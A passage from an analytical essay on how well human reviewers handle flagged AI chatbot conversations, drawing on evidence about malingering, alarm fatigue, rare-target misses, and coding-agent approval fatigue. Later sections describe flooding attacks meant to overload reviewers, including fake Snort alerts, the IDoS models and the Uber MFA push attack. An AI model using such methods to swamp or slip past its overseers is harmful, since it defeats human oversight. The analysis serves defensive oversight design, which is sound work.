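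Lambert and Bonner (1996), in *Characteristics and six-month outcome of patients who use suicide threats*, reviewed the records of 137 suicidal patients at an American veterans' hospital. They classed 45 of them, about a third, as having made contingent threats, because the patients had either tied the threat to whether they were admitted or acknowledged afterwards that they had exaggerated to get in. These patients were more likely than the other 92 to be homeless, unmarried, in legal trouble or dependent on alcohol or drugs, and to have a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder.

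Other researchers have reported lower figures, partly because they counted different things. A clinical article on MDedge, a medical news site, describes a study of 227 consecutive psychiatric emergencies in which assessors thought that 13% were feigned or exaggerated, most often for food and shelter. In *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department* (Rumschik and Appel, 2018), psychiatrists filled in a questionnaire after assessing each of 405 patients during one month. They suspected malingering (faking or exaggerating an illness for some outside benefit) to some degree in a third of the patients, and strongly or definitely in 20%. Among that 20%, the most commonly faked symptom was suicidal thinking, at 58%, and just over half wanted to be admitted.

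All 405 patients got a full assessment, including those the psychiatrists came to disbelieve, but only 4% of the strongly suspected group were admitted, about three of roughly 80 people. So in this department, words were enough to get a review but usually not the outcome the person wanted.

The same data include an important exception. When Rumschik and Appel looked at all patients under any suspicion, those who seemed to be faking suicidal thoughts were more likely to be admitted than those who seemed to be faking something else. A psychiatrist who is fairly sure that a patient is lying may still not want to risk being wrong about suicide. The threshold rule supports this caution when a miss would do great harm, so the most serious claims still carry some weight even with a sceptical reviewer.

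Clinicians' suspicion is also an unreliable sign of faking. Rissmiller and Wayslow, in *Prevalence of Malingering in Inpatient Suicide Ideators and Attempters*, compared clinicians' suspicions with what patients themselves admitted. Four of 40 inpatients indicated that they had faked suicidal thoughts or an attempt for outside benefit. A psychiatrist and a psychologist, who did not know the patients' answers, each rated how suspicious they were of every patient. Both suspected all four, but they were no better than chance at identifying the patients who had told the truth.

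If chance means 50%, each clinician would have wrongly suspected 18 of the 36 truthful patients. Only four of the 22 suspicions, or 18%, would then have been right. The sample is small, and some of the supposedly truthful patients may also have lied in the survey, which would make the clinicians look worse than they were. Even so, the result is poor for professionals who could talk to the patients in person.

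A reviewer who reads chat logs has less information in some ways than an emergency psychiatrist, since they can't see the person or ask a question and watch the reaction. But they may have weeks of earlier messages, which the psychiatrist usually doesn't. A review also costs an AI company far less than a hospital bed costs a hospital, so the company has less reason to be strict about who gets one.

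### Ambulance calls

According to *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, ambulance dispatchers give top priority to more than half of calls, of which only about 5% are critical. Dispatchers deliberately err on the side of sending an ambulance because they can't examine the patient and a missed emergency could be fatal, so lying doesn't explain the gap.

There is some evidence that callers exaggerate, though it doesn't show how many do. Møller, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Medical dispatchers’ perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*, interviewed 11 dispatchers in Copenhagen, who said some callers were humble about their symptoms and others seemed to exaggerate. The dispatchers also thought some people called because they had waited too long for help elsewhere. *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance* reports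 similar behaviour in recordings of British emergency calls about problems a family doctor could have handled. Callers who were unsure of an answer sometimes worded it so that the call would still seem urgent, and the researchers thought this might be particularly likely after callers had failed to get care elsewhere.

Completely made-up emergencies seem to be much rarer. The East of England ambulance service counted 237 hoax calls in 2024, Cambs News reported. That was 48% more than in 2021 but a small number for a service covering a whole region.

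The Danish study *Do callers to out-of-hours care misuse an option to jump the phone queue?* comes closer to testing a trigger that anyone can use freely. It looked at two telephone services that let people skip the queue by declaring their call urgent. Staff then rated how severe each case was. At one of the services, they rated between 27% and 47% of calls as "not severe", depending on whether the patient was a child or an adult and whether the caller had skipped the queue. In both services, calls about children were more often "not severe", and staff more often judged that these callers had no good reason to skip the queue. Parents' worry could explain this at least as well as cheating, but people further back in the queue wait just as long either way.

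### Online forms at the doctor's surgery

The medical evidence that most resembles a chatbot conversation comes from British general practices, where many patients now ask for an appointment by typing into an online form. Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients around Bristol. Some practitioners thought patients exaggerated in order to be seen sooner. Some patients agreed, and described choosing particular words or phrases because these got a faster response. One woman said she found the system frustrating and had to "bend it" to make it work.

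*Choreographing Triage*, an observational study of three practices, found that patients had learned vocabulary that signalled urgency, and that some attached photographs for the same purpose. The doctors who sorted the requests became wary of taking shocking descriptions at face value. When one patient graphically described vomiting blood, a doctor took it as "testing the boundaries" of whether anybody would call back. Vomiting blood can be a sign of something life-threatening, so discounting such descriptions could endanger a patient who is telling the truth.

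At the busiest of these practices, more than 300 requests could arrive in a day, usually for a single doctor to sort. A human reviewed every request, so patients didn't need special words to get a review. They were competing for a quick or face-to-face appointment, and strong language was one of the few things they could use to get one.

By contrast, one of the two software packages in the study gave patients a questionnaire, and certain answers raised automatic red flags that could redirect a person to a hospital emergency department before anyone at the practice had seen the request. With a rule like that, words alone can determine the outcome, because the review comes too late to change it.

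Exaggeration also puts people who don't exaggerate at a disadvantage. Practitioners told Archer and colleagues that some patients wrote too little for anyone to judge the risk, so staff might underestimate it and see them too late. Patients who struggled with literacy or whose first language was not English were especially likely to lose out. Others held back because they didn't know who would read the form. If doctors assume that everyone overstates their symptoms a little, they may mistake a serious problem for a minor one when a patient describes it plainly.

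### People who exaggerate may still need help

An operator might conclude that reviewers should simply turn away anybody they catch exaggerating. The follow-up studies are a strong argument against doing so.

Lambert (2002), in *Seven-Year Outcomes of Patients Evaluated for Suicidality*, reviewed the records of the same 137 veterans about seven years after their assessments. He found seven confirmed suicides and three strongly suspected ones, all among the 92 patients who had not made contingent threats. In total, 18 of those 92 patients had died, compared with two of the 45 who had made such threats, neither by suicide. The original judgement that some patients were exaggerating therefore had some predictive value.

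But four of the 45 (9%) had made at least one suicide attempt that put them in hospital, compared with 17 of the 92 others (18%). The absence of suicides among the 45 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a group of this size would have none about one time in ten even if one in 20 such patients eventually died by suicide. Lambert called his findings tentative. He pointed out that nearly all the patients were men, and that he could have missed deaths and attempts among those who had moved away.

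*Suicide and Self-Harm Outcomes Among Psychiatric Emergency Service Patients Diagnosed As Malingering* (2021), a much larger study, found a similar pattern among 4,710 patients, 236 of whom had been diagnosed as malingering. None of the 236 died by suicide within a year of leaving, compared with 16 of the other patients. But even at the other patients' rate, a group of 236 would be expected to have less than one suicide, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that their risk was lower.

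The result for self-harm was clearer and in the opposite direction. Among patients whose later visits the researchers could trace, those with a malingering diagnosis had about two and a half times the odds of returning to an emergency department after self-harm within a year, compared with those without one, after adjustment for other differences. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.35 to 4.70, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But these data make it hard to argue that doctors had correctly identified people who needed no help.

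In *Relationship Between Malingering and Suicidality in Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, Huggins used psychological tests instead of doctors' suspicions to identify faking, and classed 12.4% of the patients as probably faking some symptoms. Huggins found no link in either direction between faking and self-harm during the hospital stay, but only 15 patients harmed themselves, too few to rule out a modest link. Huggins concluded that staff should keep monitoring patients, even those they suspect of faking.

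Someone can exaggerate how urgent the danger is and still be at risk later in the year. The homelessness and addiction that led many of the veterans to make contingent threats were serious problems. Lambert suggested directing such patients to services that suited their needs and keeping hospital beds for those in more immediate danger. A chatbot operator might similarly decline the emergency response but still offer a human conversation or a referral to a housing or addiction service. This is more humane than a ban and probably safer, although it rewards the exaggeration a little.

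Labelling people as unreliable can also go wrong. In *Experiences and views of people who frequently call emergency ambulance services*, British callers said they had called only as a last resort and had believed the situation was urgent. One man realised the service had flagged him as a regular caller when staff began deflecting or cutting off the calls he made while feeling suicidal. He said he could accept the flag, but not how people treated him because of it.

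## Do repeated false alarms make people miss real ones?

The ambulance staff who cut off a regular caller's suicidal calls had apparently learned to discount one person. Staff who see mostly false alarms may learn to discount alarms in general, and then miss a real emergency. The evidence for this is less consistent than people often assume. The effect is clear in some laboratory experiments but harder to establish in hospitals, and a study of air traffic controllers found no sign of it.

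Alarm fatigue is the usual name for the drop in attention and response that follows exposure to many alarms, most of them false. The term covers at least four effects. People who distrust an alarm notice it but decide it is probably false, while people who are desensitised no longer notice it. Overloaded staff may take every alarm seriously but lack time to deal with them all. People with enough time may still overlook an emergency because emergencies are so rare among the cases they see.

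These effects need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers would shorten an overloaded queue, for example, but wouldn't make anyone trust the alarms in it.

### Distrust of an unreliable alarm

In 1984 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz called this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he shouts. Most people in experiments still respond to some alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. If they expected 30% of alarms to be real, they responded to about 30% of them. The rest used an all-or-none strategy.

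Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real can do much more harm than responding to every alarm, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose that ten of 100 alarms are real, that nobody can tell which, and that missing a real alarm is 50 times as harmful as responding to a false one. A person who responds to ten alarms at random will, on average, catch one real emergency, miss nine, and respond to nine false alarms. If each response to a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the total is 9 × 50 + 9, or 459. Responding to all 100 alarms would produce 90 units, one for each false alarm.

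In general, let p be the share of alarms that are real, and let c and L again be the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Someone who matches ignores a share 1 − p of the real alarms and responds to a share p of the false ones, so the expected cost per alarm is

p(1 − p)L + p(1 − p)c = p(1 − p)(c + L)

Responding to every alarm has an expected loss of (1 − p)c. This is lower than the expected loss from matching whenever p(c + L) > c, which is the threshold rule for escalation. Below that threshold, ignoring every alarm has the lowest expected loss, so matching is not the best choice on either side of the threshold.

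Ignoring a bad alarm frees attention for other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them about nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less and did better at the tracking task. Some distrust of alarms may therefore be a sensible way to divide attention.

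A reviewer who must open every flagged conversation is less free to ignore alarms. Distrust of the alarms would more likely make them read less carefully, which is harder for a manager to notice than an unanswered alarm.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers doing their normal jobs. They studied radar records of 497 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may soon get too close. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

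Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but the rate varied between control centres. Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later, as would be expected if false alerts had led them to stop listening. Their aircraft did not lose separation more often either.

The researchers also found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains much of the result. Controllers already watch the aircraft on radar, so they don't depend on the alarm to judge the danger. A false conflict alert may also involve two aircraft close enough to deserve a look, which would make it less irritating than an alarm about nothing.

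Just over half of these alerts were true, which is a much better record than many alarms have. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. Controllers who keep responding when half of their alerts are true might not when almost none are.

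### Hospital alarms

It is easier to measure how common false alarms are in hospitals than how they affect staff. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days, a total of 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

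A few patients produced a large share of the alarms. One accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 that the nurse scientists checked. Another, who had a persistent irregular heartbeat, averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days because the nurse had not adjusted the monitor's settings to suit the patient.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not measure how nurses responded to them. But they described a death, widely reported in 2010, that seems to be a case of desensitisation. A monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The staff may not have noticed the alarms, but anyone who had heard and ignored them would have had a reason to say they didn't remember them.

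*Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) gives the best-known figures on harm. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries. A Food and Drug Administration database listed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, added that the commission's reports covered 98 events between January 2009 and June 2012, and that hospitals are known to under-report them.

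These numbers show that alarm failures can kill people, but not how many deaths alarm fatigue caused. "Alarm-related" is a broader category, since a badly set alarm can contribute to a death without alarm fatigue. The 80 deaths in 98 reports also don't show that a missed alarm is usually fatal, because hospitals are much more likely to report cases that end badly.

### Do nurses miss the alarms that matter?

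For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to see how the nurses responded to alarms. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and only 1% on the general ward.

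The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared how long a nurse took to arrive with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
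| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue, but it could have other causes. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, so some nurses may have responded more slowly because they were busier. On the ward, the danger was an occasional very long delay rather than a general slowdown. The median response was shorter after 80 or more nonactionable alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes), but the modelled average was longer because a quarter of the alarms in the 80-or-more group went unanswered for nearly an hour or more.

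A larger study from the same hospital is more reassuring. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, researchers filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. Nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to alarms overall, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They seem to have predicted well which alarms mattered. An overall average can therefore make nurses look slow when they are rightly ignoring false alarms and responding quickly to real ones.

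The same study still contains some evidence of fatigue. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reported that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. If that increase compounds, response times would roughly triple over eight hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience also responded faster than others. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than the number in the last few hours. If so, an extra break would probably not solve the problem.

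Nurses in a Dutch neonatal unit also chose which alarms to answer. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten babies. When nurses were outside the room, they came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. But low-oxygen alarms, the most common type, typically lasted only ten seconds. Nurses were more likely to come if an alarm lasted longer, and they responded faster to babies whose condition was unstable. In a survey, the nurses didn't feel they received more alarms than they could handle.

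Hospital staff respond to alarms selectively and probably get slower as a shift goes on, but nobody has established how much of this comes from false alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* acknowledges that evidence on how strongly alarm load is linked to fatigue is lacking, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue.

### Security analysts and the time to investigate

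An overloaded team can miss emergencies even if every member stays alert and trusts the alarms. The detector that produces 10,094 flags creates 168 hours of work if each flag takes a minute to review. If that many flags arrive every day, 20 reviewers working eight hours each can do only 160 hours of it. After ten days, the backlog exceeds 80 hours, and a new case waits about four hours if reviewers take cases in order.

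Reviewers could avoid this backlog by spending 57 seconds on each case instead of 60, which is probably harmless. If the number of flags doubled, they would have to review each case in under 29 seconds, and rushing would start to make their decisions worse.

Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that check alerts about possible break-ins to computer systems, have worked under these conditions for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. It describes how analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming the queue for high severity ratings, and relying too heavily on those ratings. An attacker who knows these habits can exploit them.

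Ndichu and colleagues also propose a definition of alert fatigue that separates some of the effects the term usually combines. It uses three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy during a shift. If Q(t) is accuracy after t hours, the drop is

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

By this definition, fatigue exists when any of these quantities exceeds a limit the organisation has set. The first mostly reflects a lack of time, while ΔQ can reveal a decline among analysts who are still getting through the queue. A chatbot operator could calculate both if it could find out which decisions were wrong.

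Evidence on ΔQ is limited. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues cites *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) for analysts' impression that long runs of false positives made their decisions worse. Their impression is useful evidence, but people are not always good judges of their own accuracy, and a qualitative study can't supply the missing error rates. Most of the research in the survey is about software that might reduce analysts' load. Only nine of its 87 core studies used evidence from real operations, and the rest mainly relied on public benchmarks or simulations.

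Bad decisions can also affect software that is later trained on them. Ndichu and colleagues warn that labels from tired analysts may pass on the analysts' biases in this way. If a developer trained a new crisis detector on hurried labels, it could learn to miss the same emergencies as the staff.

### Rare emergencies are easy to overlook

A person can also miss an emergency while looking straight at it. One version of this is the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears. Wolfe and colleagues introduced the problem to laboratory research on visual search in 2005. Later work has found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and it has been hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

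Evidence from breast-cancer screening is particularly worrying because the people reading the images were experts. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), mammographers missed 30% of cancers when the cases were mixed into normal clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12% when the same images appeared in a set where cancer was common, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

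The effect may be even larger for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer might be good at recognising suicidal messages, which they see every week, but poor at recognising a plan for a mass shooting, which they may never have seen.

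If human reviewers missed 30% of the 95 real emergencies among the 10,094 flags, about 29 would go unhelped. At a 12% miss rate, about 11 would. This is only an illustration, because reading a conversation is different from searching an X-ray. But it suggests another reason to put a second detector in front of the reviewers, since emergencies would then be less rare in their queue.

The effect may be smaller for reviewers. One reason is that some misses in the laboratory are slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct an answer they had just given. A reviewer who can reopen a dismissed case has the same chance, unless the next case makes them forget it.

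Feedback also seems to matter a great deal. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who learned after each attempt whether they were right missed more Ts when Ts were rarer. For the 98 people who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses, but they made more false alarms when Ts were rarer, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking something.

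A reviewer who dismisses a chatbot conversation may never find out what happened to the person who wrote it. If Cox's result carries over, this reviewer might become too ready to see emergencies rather than too ready to dismiss them. That error could be a good one when the next step is an offer of help, but a bad one when it is a call to the police. However, finding a T among Ls is very different from finding a threat in a chat log, and the T appeared in a fifth of displays, which a reviewer would not consider rare.

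Boredom is another possible cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of reviewers, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help for long.

### People who approve a coding agent's actions

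The most relevant numbers from an AI product come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file, which hands a decision to a human much as an escalation does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests and called the problem approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

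Careful reviewers can also have high approval rates. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic's data on settings are more informative, showing that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may look more closely at plans because plans come up less often and matter more. Plans may also contain more that a user would want to change.

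Anthropic then tested how people respond to dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Humans caught six that the classifier allowed, so adding a human check after it would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

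Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is one of the few direct measurements of people getting worse at reviewing an AI system's output as requests pile up. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, and would have blocked only 17% if they had always done as well as they did early on. They missed about 83% even then, possibly because they had already formed the habit of clicking "approve" elsewhere.

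There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. People who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic kept some human review. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Far fewer decisions reach a person, and each is more likely to matter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

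### Which of these jobs is most like reviewing flagged conversations?

| Job | How it resembles reviewing flagged conversations | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital nurse | Most alarms need no action, and a miss can be fatal | Alarms interrupt other work, and the nurse can go and look at the patient |
| Air traffic controller | A trained person judges an automatic warning | The controller is already watching the aircraft, and about half of the alerts are real |
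| Security analyst | The analyst works through a queue of written records, nearly all of them harmless | The analyst can often search other records to check a suspicion |
| Radiologist | The image stays in view while an expert looks for something rare | The task is visual, and later tests can confirm the answer |
| User of a coding agent | Most requests are safe, and approving takes one click | The user wants to get on with their own project |

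Security analysts are the closest match to reviewers at an AI company. Both handle alerts as their main job, open cases one at a time and decide whether to pass them on. But some of the weakest evidence on human error comes from studies of security analysts.

Breast-cancer screening is the next best comparison, and researchers have measured its miss rates. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance experiments asked people to watch for brief signals, whereas a radiologist can study an image for as long as they like. A reviewer can do the same with a conversation, at least when the queue is short. Hospital alarms are well known but a poorer guide, because a reviewer doesn't have to notice a distant sound while busy with something else.

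The air traffic study is encouraging mainly for reviewers who can judge the danger themselves. A reviewer who sees the whole conversation and the account's history is somewhat like a controller with a radar screen. One who sees only the flagged sentence and a risk score has much less to go on besides the alarm.

No AI company appears to have published how often its reviewers dismiss real emergencies, which is the most important figure here. It is also unknown whether reviewers dismiss them more often as precision falls, as the queue grows or as a shift goes on. The speed of the crisis specialists in the study by Swaminathan and colleagues is little evidence on either question, because most of their flags were real.

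An operator could answer some of these questions by slipping old cases with known outcomes into the queue and recording what reviewers do with them at different times of day. Enough of these cases would be hard to find, because the outcome of a dismissed conversation usually stays unknown unless somebody is hurt. Even a good test would measure only how reviewers cope with accidental false alarms, not with ones that someone sends deliberately at chosen times.

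## Can an attacker flood reviewers on purpose?

In a flooding attack, someone deliberately triggers many escalations so that reviewers are slow or careless when a case that matters arrives. Security researchers showed in 2001 that outsiders could produce false alerts at will, and an attacker later got into a large company by repeating a login request until somebody approved it. But nobody seems to have measured how a deliberate flood affects people who review AI conversations, and the best estimates come from simulations.

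### Fake attacks on Snort

The closest precedent is the intrusion detector, which searches network traffic for signs of a break-in. In 2001, Snort, a widely used open-source detector, compared data packets with signatures, the patterns typical of known attacks. A harmless packet that matched a signature still set off an alert, much as a keyword rule fires on an innocent sentence containing "killing me".

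Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a tool that wrote packets to match almost all of Snort's signatures. These packets could set off several hundred different alarms, one after another or all at once. The team didn't release the tool but knew of three similar ones. One of these, Stick, could send 450 fake attacks in two seconds from random addresses. They tested only one version of Snort and didn't measure how the people reading its alerts responded.

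Patton and colleagues foresaw other tactics besides hiding a real attack among fake ones. An attacker could repeat some harmless activity until the administrator filtered it out as a false positive, then use the same activity in a real attack. This would work even on an attentive administrator. Repeated false pleas could lead a chatbot operator to make the same mistake. Patton and colleagues also warned that an attacker could feed false data to a detector that was still learning what normal traffic looked like.

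They proposed two changes to detectors. One was to vary the matching method at random, so that an attacker who knew the signatures couldn't be sure of triggering an alert. The other, which they thought more powerful, was to check whether a suspicious packet belonged to a real connection. Computers normally open a connection under TCP, one of the internet's main protocols, by exchanging three short messages called a handshake. A packet forged to trigger an alert often arrives with no handshake before it.

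Snort soon gained such a check. Snort's author, Martin Roesch, announced it in a June 2001 mailing-list message, which Nilsen (2001) quoted in full in *RE: Stream4 and other stuff*. With the option on, Snort raised alerts about TCP traffic only if it had seen a handshake or other two-way communication. Roesch wrote that it then completely ignored TCP floods from Stick and a similar tool, Snot. Cisco's product documentation page *State-Related TCP Exploits* describes the same defence and explains that it lets analysts concentrate on attacks within real connections. The check is harder to apply to protocols that have no handshake.

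This defence worked because the fake packets lacked something that a real attack over TCP needed. A false emergency typed into a chatbot can't be filtered out this way, because it comes from a real account in a real conversation.

### A model of an overloaded operator

In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, Huang and Zhu (2021) named attacks that flood people and modeled them mathematically. An informational denial-of-service attack gives a person so many feints, or fake attacks, to examine that they can't find the real one, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack overloads a computer.

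Their second paper, *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), gives the example of an attacker who is already inside a nuclear power plant's computer systems. The attacker keeps the operators busy with repeated failed logins while gradually changing the reactor's temperature. The paper models an operator whose stress rises with each alert that arrives during an inspection. Following the Yerkes–Dodson law, a rule from psychology, the operator works well under moderate stress but less efficiently beyond some point. At 50% efficiency, for instance, 20 seconds of inspection achieve only as much as 10 seconds at full efficiency, so an alert that needs 15 remains unresolved.

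A simpler version of the model assumes that operators drop whatever they are doing when a new alert appears. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate of β per second, and an inspection takes d seconds. The chance of finishing before the next interruption is

e^(−βd)

If an alert arrives every 15 seconds on average and an inspection takes 15 seconds, βd is 1 and the operator finishes 37% of inspections. If the attacker doubles the rate of alerts, the operator finishes only 14%. Feints that take twice as long to check would have the same effect, because the percentage depends only on βd. So a few detailed, believable false emergencies could burden reviewers as much as a larger number of crude ones.

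Huang and Zhu's defence is to make some alerts less noticeable, for example by showing them in a pale colour or without a sound, so that the operator can finish the current inspection. If the software mutes the next m alerts, the chance of finishing rises to

e^(−βd) × [1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!]

With βd equal to 1, muting three alerts raises it from 37% to 98%. But the operator may never look at those three alerts, and one of them could be the real attack. In one of Huang and Zhu's simulations, the total risk fell as m increased from one to about four and then rose again. In another, the penalty for leaving an alert unexamined was so large relative to the benefit of a correct decision that muting only increased the risk, and the operator did better by looking briefly at as many alerts as possible. Emergency review may often resemble the second simulation, since someone can die if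 a real emergency is missed.

In the *RADAMS* simulations, software that learned how many alerts to mute reduced the risk by between 16% and 20%, depending on the type of alert. But when a feint took a tenth of the resources of a real attack and more than 80% of attacks were feints, the risk was equally high with and without the software. This case is the most similar to a chatbot, because typing a false emergency takes almost no effort. Huang and Zhu tested the software on simulated operators, so even the 20% reduction depends on whether real people behave like the model.

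### Repeated login requests at Uber

In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's internal systems by repeatedly trying to log in to a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker already had the contractor's password, probably bought on the dark web. Each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval. These requests kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

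The attacker then got into several employees' accounts and gained wider access to tools such as Slack. They downloaded some internal messages and accessed or downloaded information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber said that month, while still investigating, that it had found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or the systems that run its apps.

*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes this technique as a way to exploit login-approval fatigue. An attacker with a stolen password can send hundreds of requests in a short time. The account's owner may approve one by accident, to stop the interruptions, or because they assume it is genuine. Uber did not publish how many requests the contractor received or why they accepted one, so the cause may have been confusion rather than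 fatigue.

CISA recommends number matching for organisations that can't yet adopt a stronger login method. The login screen shows a number, which the account owner must type into their phone to approve the request. An owner who can't see the attacker's screen doesn't know the number, so sending more requests achieves little.

The Uber attacker got past a human check by asking repeatedly, but that differs from flooding a review team. The attacker needed one approval from one person, and every request was for the same thing. Somebody flooding an AI company's reviewers would want them to overlook a particular case among many different ones.

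Too many requests can also lead people to stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents that work with users' files and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. These requests came from ordinary work, but an attacker who could generate more might push more users to switch off review.

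### Turan's guard for coding agents

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a flooding attack on a person who reviews an AI coding agent's actions. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for ambiguous ones. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest to the reviewer.

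Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions by hand. He judged that 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 were dangerous enough to block. He chose mostly hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions (such as installing a software package), 23 disguised or otherwise adversarial ones, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless.

To find out how far reviewers might disagree with one another, Turan had language models play three personas: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

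κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often the reviewers agreed and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The personas scored 0.52, about half the possible agreement beyond chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but many of the "correct" answers in the study are clearly open to dispute.

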